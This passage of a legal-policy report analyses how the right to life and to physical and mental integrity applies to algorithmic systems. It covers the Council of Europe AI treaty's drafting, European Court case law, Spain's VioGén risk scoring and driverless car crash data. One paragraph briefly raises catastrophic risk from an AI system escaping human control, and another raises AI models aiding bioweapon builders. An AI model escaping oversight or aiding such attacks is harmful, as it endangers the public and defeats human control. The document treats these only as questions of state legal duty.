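# Algorithmic systems and the rights to life and to physical and mental integrity: the duty to prevent harm to people and the biosphere

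## What does the principle say, and where does it come from?

The Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) proposed the prevention-of-harm principle in 2020 as one of nine principles for governing AI. The principle requires protection of human bodies and minds and the biosphere from AI systems, with additional safeguards for vulnerable people. The Council of Europe is the international organisation in Strasbourg behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and is separate from the European Union. Its member states (47 at the time, 46 since they expelled Russia in 2022) were considering a treaty on AI and asked CAHAI to work out what it could contain.

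The treaty followed in 2024, and it has no article on prevention of harm. Anyone who wants to hold a government to the principle therefore has to rely on older law, above all the right to life and the right to physical and mental integrity. The rest of this report examines how far those two rights can support the principle.

CAHAI's *Draft Feasibility Study* (Council of Europe, 2020) uses "AI system" broadly, to cover both machine learning and older programs that follow hand-written rules. The wider name for all of these is "algorithmic systems", meaning software that turns data into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

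### Human rights and the states they bind

A human right is a claim that every person holds simply by being human. The Alan Turing Institute's primer on CAHAI's work for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), describes rights that everyone has "from cradle to grave". Governments must respect, protect and fulfil these rights, and people can seek a legal remedy when a government violates them.

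The claim is against the state. If a company's delivery robot runs over a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the company under ordinary injury law, but cannot take it to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states.

Lawyers divide the state's duties into two kinds. A negative obligation is a duty not to violate the right. For example, police officers must not kill without justification, regardless of their software's output. A positive obligation is a duty to take reasonable steps to protect the right, including against private companies. States can meet it through product safety laws, inspectors who can order recalls, and courts that hear injury claims. Because this duty requires only reasonable steps, a death does not by itself prove that the state breached it.

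Private companies build and run most algorithmic systems, so for most of these systems the positive obligation is the one that matters. In the final version of its study, which the Council of Europe published in December 2020, CAHAI wrote that Council of Europe treaties address states and reach companies only indirectly, through the laws that states pass and enforce. Companies also have a "corporate responsibility to respect" human rights under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but those principles are not a treaty and no court enforces them as one.

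A handful of instruments contain most of the rights at issue:

- The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) came first. It does not bind states, but most later treaties build on it.
- The European Convention on Human Rights, which states drafted in 1950 and which took effect in 1953, protects civil and political rights. Individuals can enforce it before the court in Strasbourg.
- The European Social Charter (1961, revised in 1996) covers health, housing, working conditions and social security. It has a supervising committee and no court.
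- The two UN covenants of 1966 split the field in the same way. One covers civil and political rights, including the right to life, and the other economic, social and cultural rights, including health.
- The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union has had full legal force since 2009. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

The split between the two families of rights matters in practice because the right to life belongs to the family with a strong court, while the right to health, which is closer to what most people mean by "wellbeing", belongs largely to the family without one.

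### The wording and the table

The principle has two sentences in the primer. The first calls for protection of people's physical and mental integrity and of the "sustainability of the biosphere", and for "additional safeguards" for "the vulnerable". The second is stricter: "AI systems must not be permitted to adversely impact human wellbeing or planetary health." Physical and mental integrity is a person's interest in having a body and mind free from serious unwanted interference or damage. Planetary health is the health of human civilisation and the state of the natural systems it depends on.

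Leslie and colleagues then match each of the nine principles, in a table, with rights that individuals could invoke and obligations for states. For prevention of harm, they list the right to life and to physical and mental integrity, a right to the protection of the environment, and a right to the "sustainability of the community and biosphere".

Alongside these rights, the principle sets out three duties for states. States should see to it that anyone who builds or deploys an AI system takes "adequate measures" to minimise the physical or mental harm it could do to people, society and the environment. They should also ensure that adequate requirements for safety, security and robustness exist, and that developers and deployers comply with them. Finally, they should ensure that AI systems are developed and used sustainably, in line with environmental standards.

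The table comes from the CAHAI study, which describes the duties in more detail. For instance, a potentially harmful system might run only for people who have opted in. Where that is impossible, people should get clear instructions for opting out and learn what alternatives without AI exist. Testing should happen before use and at intervals throughout a system's life, and the requirements should cover accuracy, data quality and resistance to attack.

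Neither document separates existing rights from new ones. CAHAI wrote only that the rights in its lists might be existing ones, new ones tailored to AI, or clarifications of existing ones. Several governments raised the issue at the December 2020 session, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). The Netherlands and Sweden asked for clarity about which rights already existed. Russia wanted "emerging rights" with no basis in existing documents kept apart from those in the European Convention. Finland remarked that new human rights seemed to be emerging. The Netherlands also wanted any new right to be necessary, useful and proportionate, and the final study includes that test.

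The right to life is already law, and it is the only entry CAHAI listed under this principle with an article number (Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights).

The right to physical and mental integrity existed too, but it was more scattered. The EU Charter has an article on it. The European Convention does not, and the Council of Europe's draft study of November 2020 placed "physical, psychological and moral integrity" under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. CAHAI put integrity beside the right to life under the principle of human dignity as well, and under human autonomy it urged companies to avoid "attention economy" designs to protect people's physical and mental integrity.

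The right to the protection of the environment was only partly established in law. Regional treaties in Africa and the Americas and many national constitutions recognised versions of it, but the European Convention did not include it. The UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment only in 2022, in a resolution that does not bind states.

The right to the sustainability of the community and biosphere was a new proposal, and no major human rights treaty contains it. It fits awkwardly with other human rights because those ordinarily belong to people who can say they were individually harmed, whereas the decline of the biosphere affects everyone at once.

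So the principle's protection of people had a basis in enforceable European law from the start, but its protection of the planet depended largely on what the new treaty would contain.

### From ethics guidelines to a legal study

The principle predates CAHAI. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, built on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Under prevention of harm, AI systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse. The experts linked this principle to human dignity and to mental and physical integrity, asked for greater attention to vulnerable people, and extended it to the natural environment and all living beings. The guidelines were moral guidance, so nobody could bring a legal case based on them.

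The passage on harm in CAHAI's November 2020 draft borrows much of its wording from the 2019 guidelines, including the examples of unequal power between employers and employees, businesses and consumers, and governments and citizens. But CAHAI credited its list of principles to a report by M. Ienca and E. Vayena and to its own discussions, and cited the 2019 guidelines elsewhere, on human oversight.

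The committee added law by attaching rights and state duties to each principle. This was its remedy for the shortcomings of ethics guidelines, which, it complained in the same draft, are not binding, rest on a variety of theories and lack the universal reach of human rights standards.

The passage changed again before CAHAI adopted the study on 17 December 2020. The draft's "adequate safeguards" for more vulnerable people became "additional" safeguards, the wording the primer kept. The drafters also put environmental harm on the list of harms that states should guard against, explaining that people rely on a safe and healthy natural environment to live. This connects the two halves of the principle, since the biosphere matters because human lives depend on it. That argument fits human rights law much better than a free-standing right to sustainability does.

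### Forbidding harm and minimising it

The primer states without qualification that AI systems must not be permitted to have an adverse impact. This is in tension with the first duty attached to the principle, which is only to "minimise" harm through "adequate measures".

The two standards give different answers in ordinary cases. Suppose that automatic braking software prevents many collisions and causes a few. The flat sentence would rule it out because it has an adverse impact on the people in those few. Under the duty, it could stay on the road if the maker had done what it reasonably could about the failures. Taken literally, the environmental half is stricter still. It would ban computing, because every data centre has some adverse effect through the electricity and hardware it uses.

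The unqualified sentence is Leslie and colleagues' own wording. CAHAI wrote in its study that integrity must be "adequately protected" and that states should put safeguards in place to "minimise and prevent" harm. These safeguards should follow a risk-based approach, meaning that the rules get stricter as the danger rises. CAHAI opened the passage by observing that AI can itself reduce the risk of harm, which makes sense only if one is prepared to weigh harms against each other. Leslie and colleagues condensed three paragraphs of the study into two sentences and left out the qualifications. Their second sentence is closer in spirit to the 2019 ethics guidelines than to the study it summarises. They also state that the opinions in the primer are their own and do not necessarily reflect Council of Europe policy.

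For legal purposes the softer standard is the better guide, because it resembles the positive obligations that courts already apply. But it also has a weakness, which is that a duty to "minimise" harm doesn't limit how much harm a system may do. A system can cause as little damage as its kind allows and still cause a great deal, and then the question is whether anyone should use it at all.

CAHAI said that states should take a precautionary approach, up to and including prohibition, where high risk combines with high uncertainty. The primer similarly says that governments should consider prohibitions where precaution is not enough to mitigate the risk. Neither document specifies when a risk becomes too high. The Council of Europe later produced HUDERIA, a non-binding assessment method, to help with that judgment.

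### What became of the principle in the treaty

The principle became weaker almost as soon as the talks moved from principles to treaty text. In December 2021 CAHAI finished its last paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). It proposed a provision on preventing "unlawful harm", a term still to be defined. The word "unlawful" leaves out any harm that existing law allows. The paper also proposed separate provisions for vulnerable groups, including children, but reduced sustainability to an issue that negotiators should consider "in a suitable manner".

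According to the paper, CAHAI also feared that a new treaty would duplicate or fragment existing human rights law. It wanted rights restated for AI only where careful examination had shown that existing standards could not protect people well enough. On that view, an article repeating the right to life would have been unnecessary at best.

A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022. Its chair prepared the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), dated 6 January 2023, as a starting point for negotiation. Two of its articles recognisably derive from the prevention-of-harm principle. Article 6 would have had states aim at "minimising and, to the extent possible, preventing" unlawful harm to human rights from the inappropriate use of AI by public authorities. Article 11 would have required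 each state to take "the necessary measures to preserve public health and the environment" wherever an AI system was in use. Unlike Article 6, it did not refer to minimising harm or restrict the duty to unlawful harm.

Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) omitted both Article 11 and the article on unlawful harm. It kept the environment only as a factor for states to consider in their rules on risk management. Its chapter of principles mentioned health, but as one of the grounds on which a state could make exceptions to those principles.

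Civil society groups were unhappy with the general direction. In a July 2023 statement published by the Swiss digital rights association Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), they argued that the treaty should respect rights found in other conventions and not recast them as "mere principles".

The clause returned in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, after the second reading. Article 11 was now headed "Preservation of health [and the environment]". Square brackets in a treaty draft mark words that negotiators have not agreed on, so the reference to health was more settled than the reference to the environment, although every provision was still open to reservations.

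The text that the committee finalised in March 2024 omitted the whole article, including the unbracketed half. Only a passage in the preamble remains, in both the March draft and the adopted version. It encourages consideration of "wider risks and impacts", including those to human health, the environment, employment and labour. A preamble can help a court interpret a treaty, but it imposes no duty.

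The drafts do not explain the removal. One plausible reason is that the treaty's declared purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a government that disliked the clause could argue that the environment falls outside that purpose.

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Its chapter of principles covers human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. A separate article among the general obligations covers democracy and the rule of law. Prevention of harm is therefore the only one of CAHAI's nine principles without a matching article.

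The most closely related principles are reliability and safe innovation, but neither is very close to this one. Reliability is about whether a system's quality and security are adequate and whether people can trust its output. A perfectly reliable system can still do harm if its operator intends that harm or is willing to accept it. Safe innovation is about giving developers supervised settings in which to test new systems.

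The treaty does protect people through other provisions. States must keep activities involving AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations, which for members of the Council of Europe include the right to life and the right to integrity. States must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights. They must take due account of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and of people with disabilities, a narrower group than the primer's "the vulnerable". The treaty has no comparable provisions for the biosphere, and covers damage to it only where that damage also violates somebody's human rights.

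### The treaty's status

The Framework Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It was not in force on 23 October 2026, according to the official register kept by the Dutch government, although several websites report that it is. On that date, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* page gave no date of entry into force. Of the 21 signatories it listed, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Canada, only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

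A state that signs a treaty signals its intention to be bound, but it agrees to be bound only when it ratifies. The Framework Convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the 21 signatories are member states, and none of those 15 had ratified the convention as of late October.

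Even once in force, the treaty would let governments either apply its principles and obligations directly to private companies or deal with the risks from companies by "other appropriate measures". The declarations so far in the Dutch Treaty Database include both choices. Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations directly, and the EU said it would do so through its 2024 AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

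## When does the right to life require a state to act against a risk?

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted the article as placing three positive obligations on states: to regulate activities that endanger life, to take practical steps to protect people they know or ought to know are in danger, and to investigate deaths. The Court's staff summarise the case law in the *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which does not bind the judges. According to the guide, the duty to protect life applies to any activity, "whether public or not", in which life may be at stake.

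The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have applied these duties to an AI system yet. The 50 most recent entries in its *Article 2*, an online list of notable right-to-life cases, run from June 2021 to 24 November 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions an AI system. The Court has dealt with related technology under other articles. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found violations of privacy and free expression after Moscow police used facial recognition to track down a peaceful protester. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the Convention applies to AI but does not predict future judgments. Applying Article 2 to algorithmic systems therefore means arguing by analogy from cases about other risks, such as those involving rubbish tips, stalkers and hospitals.

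### The duty to regulate

In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried the slum houses below it, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the Court held that Turkey had violated Article 2, although no official had intended the deaths.

For dangerous activities of this kind, states need rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision that oblige the people in charge to take practical precautions. The public must be able to get information about the danger, and there must be procedures for finding technical shortcomings and the mistakes of those responsible. For driverless cars, this would plausibly mean requiring a permit before they use public roads, giving inspectors access to the test data, and making crash reporting compulsory.

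According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the state must reduce the risk "to a reasonable minimum". If someone dies anyway, the state is responsible only if its rules or controls were insufficient, not if the cause was one person's negligence or an unlucky series of events. Suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian because an engineer skipped a compulsory test. The state has probably met its duty if inspectors were checking compliance. If no law required the test, the victim's family has a much stronger case against the state.

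States also have a wide choice of means in "difficult social and technical spheres", and a government that neglects one measure can still comply through another. Article 2 therefore does not require a statute specific to AI, provided that ordinary safety law covers the danger and is enforced.

It is unclear whether the Court would treat any algorithmic system as dangerous in itself, as it does heavy industry. The duty to regulate does not depend on that classification, because the Court has also applied it to road traffic, deep-sea diving and a playground. But the classification would probably affect how demanding the rules had to be.

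### The duty to protect a person in danger

The rule for individual danger comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher became fixated on a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman, and after a series of incidents that the police knew about, he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The Court found no violation, but it set the test it has used since. Authorities breach Article 2 if they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's criminal acts, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it.

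**Knowledge.** A state cannot rely on ignorance that it could have remedied, because the test includes what it "ought to have known". If software generated a warning that nobody read, this would probably count against the police. But judges must consider what was known at the time, without hindsight. This matters when a program has processed thousands of similar cases and only one ended in a killing.

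The Court has never precisely defined **immediacy**, but it does not require the authorities to know the date and place of an attack. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), a domestic violence case, six reported episodes and a man prowling near the victim with knives and guns were enough to make the attack foreseeable.

The state usually has a duty to act only if the police could identify in advance who was in danger. The Court has relaxed this requirement where the state released a dangerous person, as when prisoners on leave committed murder.

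The state must take reasonable measures, so a sensible response that fails is not a violation. The police have limited resources, and suspects' rights to liberty and privacy restrict what the police may do to them.

The same test applies, with adjustments, to suicide. So far the Court has used it mainly for prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients, all of whom are under considerable state control. Extending it to someone talking to a commercial chatbot at home would be a large step, since the authorities would seldom know of the person.

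A family must also connect the state's failure to the death, but the connection can be fairly loose. The leading statement comes from *E. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2002), in which social workers had failed to monitor a man who abused his partner's children. The Court found it sufficient that the neglected measures had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", without asking whether the abuse would have stopped "but for" the failure. The case concerned Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, and in *Opuz* the Court applied the standard to a killing.

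This helps people who complain about software, because they can rarely prove that a better risk score would have saved a particular life. They need to show only that a better assessment would have created a realistic chance of preventing the death. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues that causation cannot be separated from what the state knew and what one could reasonably ask of it. A weak causal link is easier to accept when officials controlled the situation and had clear warning.

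### Medical errors

The Court is more lenient toward states when the risk comes from hospital care. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), a man died after a routine nasal operation and a series of complications, and his widow blamed careless treatment. The Court held that negligence by doctors does not normally make the state responsible under the duty to protect life, as long as the state has adequate rules for hospitals and enforces them.

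There are two exceptions. One is where staff knowingly deny a patient life-saving emergency treatment. The other is where a systemic fault in hospital services deprives patients of such treatment, and the authorities knew or ought to have known about the fault and did nothing. A gap in the regulations is also not enough by itself; it must have harmed the patient.

Under this rule, a radiologist who relies on a program's wrong reading of a scan has made an ordinary medical error, and the remedy is a negligence claim in a national court. The exception might apply if a health service kept using triage software that it knew was causing emergency patients to be turned away, because that would look like a systemic fault and the patients would have been denied the kind of treatment the exception covers. Most errors by diagnostic software fall well short of this.

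### The duty to investigate

The widow in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes* did win on another point, because the Portuguese legal system had not dealt with her complaint effectively. An investigation under Article 2 must be independent, adequate and reasonably prompt, and it must involve the family as far as their interests require. A civil claim can be enough for negligent deaths, but in *Öneryıldız* the Court required a criminal-law response because officials had understood the danger and disregarded it.

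The duty to investigate may be unusually important for algorithmic systems. To find out why a program failed, investigators need its logs, the version that was running and its input data. A company may have overwritten these or may regard them as trade secrets. If national law gives investigators no way to obtain and preserve them, the inquiry cannot establish what happened, and the state could be in breach even if it did nothing wrong before the death.

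### How Spain scores the danger to women

The Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. It is a rare example of software used to make the kind of risk assessment that the *Osman* test describes. López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, called it a "simple algorithm" in a statement to AlgorithmWatch for *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. It gives more weight to the questions that research has linked more closely to repeat violence, but he declined to disclose the formula.

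When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a questionnaire. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a version with 35 questions, covering the violence, the man's access to weapons, his mental health, and whether the woman had left him or was thinking of leaving. The program then rated her risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme, and this rating determined the police response. A medium score meant a follow-up within 30 days, a high score meant one within a week, and an extreme score meant protection around the clock. Prosecutors and judges also saw the score.

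The police received a new assessment protocol in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), and the "negligible" level has since disappeared from the official statistics. At the end of October 2026 there were 106,992 active cases, as reported by Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*:

| Risk level | Active cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
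| Low | 89,541 | 83.7% |
| Medium | 16,405 | 15.3% |
| High | 1,026 | 0.96% |
| Extreme | 20 | 0.02% |

A low risk score does not mean that a woman is safe. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm, according to Interior Ministry figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The true rates are presumably higher, since some women will not have gone back to the police. At least 247 women had been killed by a partner or former partner after an assessment, which the ministry put at roughly 0.03% of the 814,000 victims who had reported violence since 2007.

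The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* summarises a review of 98 of these killings, which found that 55 of the women had a score of negligible or low. The score still carries information, because the bottom levels held 56% of the women in the review but around 83% of all active cases in 2024. These figures come from different periods, but if they are comparable, a woman with a low score was about a quarter as likely to be killed as a woman with a higher one. Police protection for women with higher scores may have narrowed the gap. Most of the deaths still occur in the bottom group because it is so large, and the women in it get the least protection.

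Critics also doubt that the police treat the score as mere advice. The Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGen System* reports that officers can raise the score but leave it unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas also counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported abuse but had not received a risk level that brings police protection, and it claims that the system issues only as many "extreme" scores as police resources allow. These findings need some care because the period starts four years before VioGén existed, and Eticas relied on interviews and public information after the ministry turned down its offer of an internal audit. The ministry dismissed the results because Eticas lacked internal access, an objection that is a little hard to accept because the ministry itself had refused that access. The ministry also says that police protection substantially reduces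 the likelihood of further violence.

The tool cannot help women whom the police never hear about. Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain by 23 November 2026. Elia reports that 13 of the women had made an earlier complaint. Eight had a restraining order in force when they died, so in those cases the authorities had recognised a danger, but the protection failed.

### What *Kurt v. Austria* requires of such a tool

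In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court explained in some detail how the police must assess this kind of danger. A woman had reported her husband for rape, beatings and threats to kill their children. The police banned him from her home and her parents' home, but not from his son's school. Three days later he took his son out of class, with the teacher's permission, and killed him. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, found no violation of Article 2 by 10 votes to 7, according to 5 Essex's *Kurt v Austria*. The police had acted at once, questioned everyone involved and checked for registered weapons. In the majority's view, they could not have recognised a real and immediate risk to the boy at school.

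The general part of the judgment, available on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, matters more for VioGén than the outcome does. It requires authorities to carry out a "lethality risk assessment" that is autonomous, proactive and comprehensive. They must gather information themselves and not rely only on the victim's own view of the danger. They must also consider everyone at risk, including children, keep a basic record, and tell the victim the result. The Court approved of standardised checklists based on sound research, but also called the judgment of well-trained officers "essential in each case".

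So using a tool like VioGén is compatible with Article 2, and in some respects follows the Court's recommendations. Of the 42 states in the Court's survey, 26 already used standardised tools made for domestic violence cases. A wrong score is not in itself a violation. Spain nevertheless looks open to challenge on three points.

The main score predicts another assault, whereas the duty in *Kurt* is to assess the danger of death. Spain partly addresses this with a separate flag for signs of very serious or lethal violence, which covered 14,037 cases in October 2026. Since only 1,046 women had a high or extreme score, most of the flagged cases must be at the lower levels. The important question is therefore whether the flag leads to real protection at those levels.

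Officers' deference to the score is another difficulty. The 95% figure does not prove that they have stopped using their own judgment, because they might agree with the program when it is right. But if an officer accepts a low score despite the alarming facts in front of her, the score is no excuse under a test based on what she ought to have known.

The *Osman* test allows the police to consider their budget when they choose protective measures. Letting the budget determine the estimate of the risk would be different, because *Kurt* requires measures to match the assessed danger. If Eticas is right that extreme scores are rationed, this would be the most serious legal defect in the system. Resources are also short at the next stage. In an interview with Bolaños (2026), *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, Spain's senior prosecutor for violence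 against women called the current version of VioGén a "good" tool but said that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist.

The death of a woman named Lina in Benalmádena shows how these points would apply together. In January 2025 she told the police that her former partner, who had been violent before, had threatened her and raised his hand to hit her. VioGén put her at medium risk, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, before the 30-day follow-up was due, he allegedly let himself in with his own key and the flat caught fire with her inside. The European Court of Human Rights would ask what else the police could have discovered the day she reported him, whether they considered her risk of death separately, and whether a restraining order or a new lock had a real prospect of changing the outcome. Her family would have an arguable but difficult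 case.

Some judges object to the test itself. In a separate opinion in *Kurt*, which Lexploria reproduces, Judge Hüseynov agreed with the result but objected that applying *Osman* so firmly overlooked how domestic violence differs from other crime. The majority kept the test but loosened the requirement of immediacy for domestic violence cases, because such violence tends to recur and escalate.

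Spanish law can be more generous than the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, ordered the Interior Ministry to compensate the family of a woman killed by a man she had reported. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, treats the ruling as one on state liability for defective control of a risk assessment. A claim in the national courts is usually more practical for relatives, who must normally use domestic remedies before they can apply to Strasbourg anyway.

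### The wider United Nations reading

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil rights covenant, reads the right to life more broadly. Its General Comment 36 (2018) says states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including those from private companies. The committee does not require the threat to be immediate or the victim to be identifiable, and a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. The committee also says states should address general conditions in society that can endanger life, such as traffic accidents, industrial accidents and gun violence.

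Unsafe software in cars or hospitals clearly fits that list. But a general comment is an interpretation and does not bind states as a judgment does. The committee is also stricter with individual complaints. In 1996 it rejected a complaint by residents of French Polynesia about French nuclear tests, because they had not shown that the tests had harmed them or were about to. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and the committee was unwilling to settle their disagreement.

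### Autonomous weapons

States have far less room for judgment when they use lethal force themselves than when they protect people from others. Article 2 permits lethal force only where it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape or put down a riot.

An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, is hard to reconcile with that rule in ordinary policing. The Court normally asks whether the officer who fired honestly believed, for good reasons, that force was necessary. Because a machine has no beliefs, judges would have to examine the decisions of the people who planned the operation and chose the weapon. The Court has examined such decisions since *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), a case about soldiers who shot three suspected bombers in Gibraltar. The planners would need to show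 that the weapon could recognise a surrender or a bystander, and few could do so convincingly.

The Convention allows states to derogate from Article 2 for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. The detailed rules then come mainly from the law of armed conflict. The Human Rights Committee says in General Comment 36 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

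States have been discussing specific rules on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain weapons. By October 2026, a CCW committee chair had proposed negotiating a new protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries had just backed a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the treaty's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

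On 21 November 2026 the UN arms conference stopped short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft them, but left open whether the result would be binding, as *The Science Diplomat* reported that month. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The conference works by consensus, so a large majority could not overrule them. Existing human rights law and the law of armed conflict still apply.

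### Risks with no identifiable victim

Many of the risks from algorithmic systems are statistical. A triage program might wrongly send home one patient in 20,000, who then dies. Nobody can identify that patient in advance, so the *Osman* test does not help. The duty to regulate applies because it protects the public at large, but a court will usually consider that duty only after a death or near-death, and each family will have to show that weak regulation affected their own relative.

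Stoyanova's 2023 book *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* distinguishes the duty to build an adequate regulatory framework from the duty to rescue particular people. The requirement that a risk be immediate applies to the duty to rescue. Stoyanova also recognizes the danger of expanding either duty, since a state that must prevent every harm will want to monitor and control much of private life. This concern is realistic for AI because a government could try to justify reading everyone's chatbot conversations as a way of protecting lives.

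The most promising precedent for large-scale risks is *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020). The police had let a student keep his gun despite worrying posts on the internet, and he killed ten people at his college. The Court found a violation even though it did not think the police should have foreseen an attack on particular people. It reasoned that firearms are so dangerous that the state must rigorously apply safeguards against their misuse. One could make the same argument about an AI model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. The Court would have to accept that such a model is inherently dangerous in the way a gun is, although most people use it for harmless things.

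It is harder still to show that the right to life requires a state to act against catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping human control and killing very many people. Governments could not easily claim to be unaware of such risks, because in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But in a 2024 climate case the European Court of Human Rights required a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat" to the life of a specific applicant, close enough in time to the harm. This test would be hard to meet because experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen. The nuclear tests complaint failed in similar circumstances.

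Supporters of a wider duty can point to earthquakes. States cannot predict when one will strike, yet the Court expects them to prepare for foreseeable disasters and limit the damage. The comparison holds for timing, but seismologists can estimate the danger of earthquakes from centuries of records, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The duty to regulate seems broad enough to require governments to study the risk and take sensible precautions. A court is much less likely to order a particular precaution, such as a ban on training larger models, before any disaster has occurred.

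A catastrophe could also prevent future people from ever being born, and the right to life does little to protect them. Legal scholars have debated this mostly in connection with the climate. Stephen Humphreys, in *Against Future Generations* (2022), objected that talk of future people distracts from what states owe to those already suffering. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and two colleagues defended the idea in a 2023 reply. Courts can apply Article 2 as it stands without settling this debate, because an AI disaster on that scale would kill people who are alive now and already have the right.

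## Where have algorithmic systems cost lives, and where have they saved them?

Several tests under Article 2 depend on what a government knew, or ought to have known, about a danger. How much is known about algorithmic systems varies widely by field. Researchers have compared driverless cars with human drivers over many millions of miles and tested AI-supported breast screening in a randomised trial, and the software did well in both cases. The evidence on programs that ration home care, insurance cover and welfare comes mostly from lawsuits and public inquiries, which usually begin only after someone alleges that a system has caused harm.

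### Driverless cars

In the United States, companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but not how far the cars drove. The good results below are only for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies do not, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them.

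The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Driverless car companies have to report even crashes that leave only a scratch, which human drivers often don't report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh and colleagues (2026) therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of the crashes that met it involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

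The advantage varied by city. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's cars crashed 35% less often than human drivers in San Francisco, 71% less in Los Angeles and 76% less in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, but its cars had driven only 555,000 miles there, so that result depends on a handful of crashes at most. The comparison left out freeways.

Waymo publishes newer figures, using a method its researchers have described in peer-reviewed papers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with average drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The company counts crashes regardless of fault. For example, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026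 report of a speeding SUV hitting a Waymo car stopped at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

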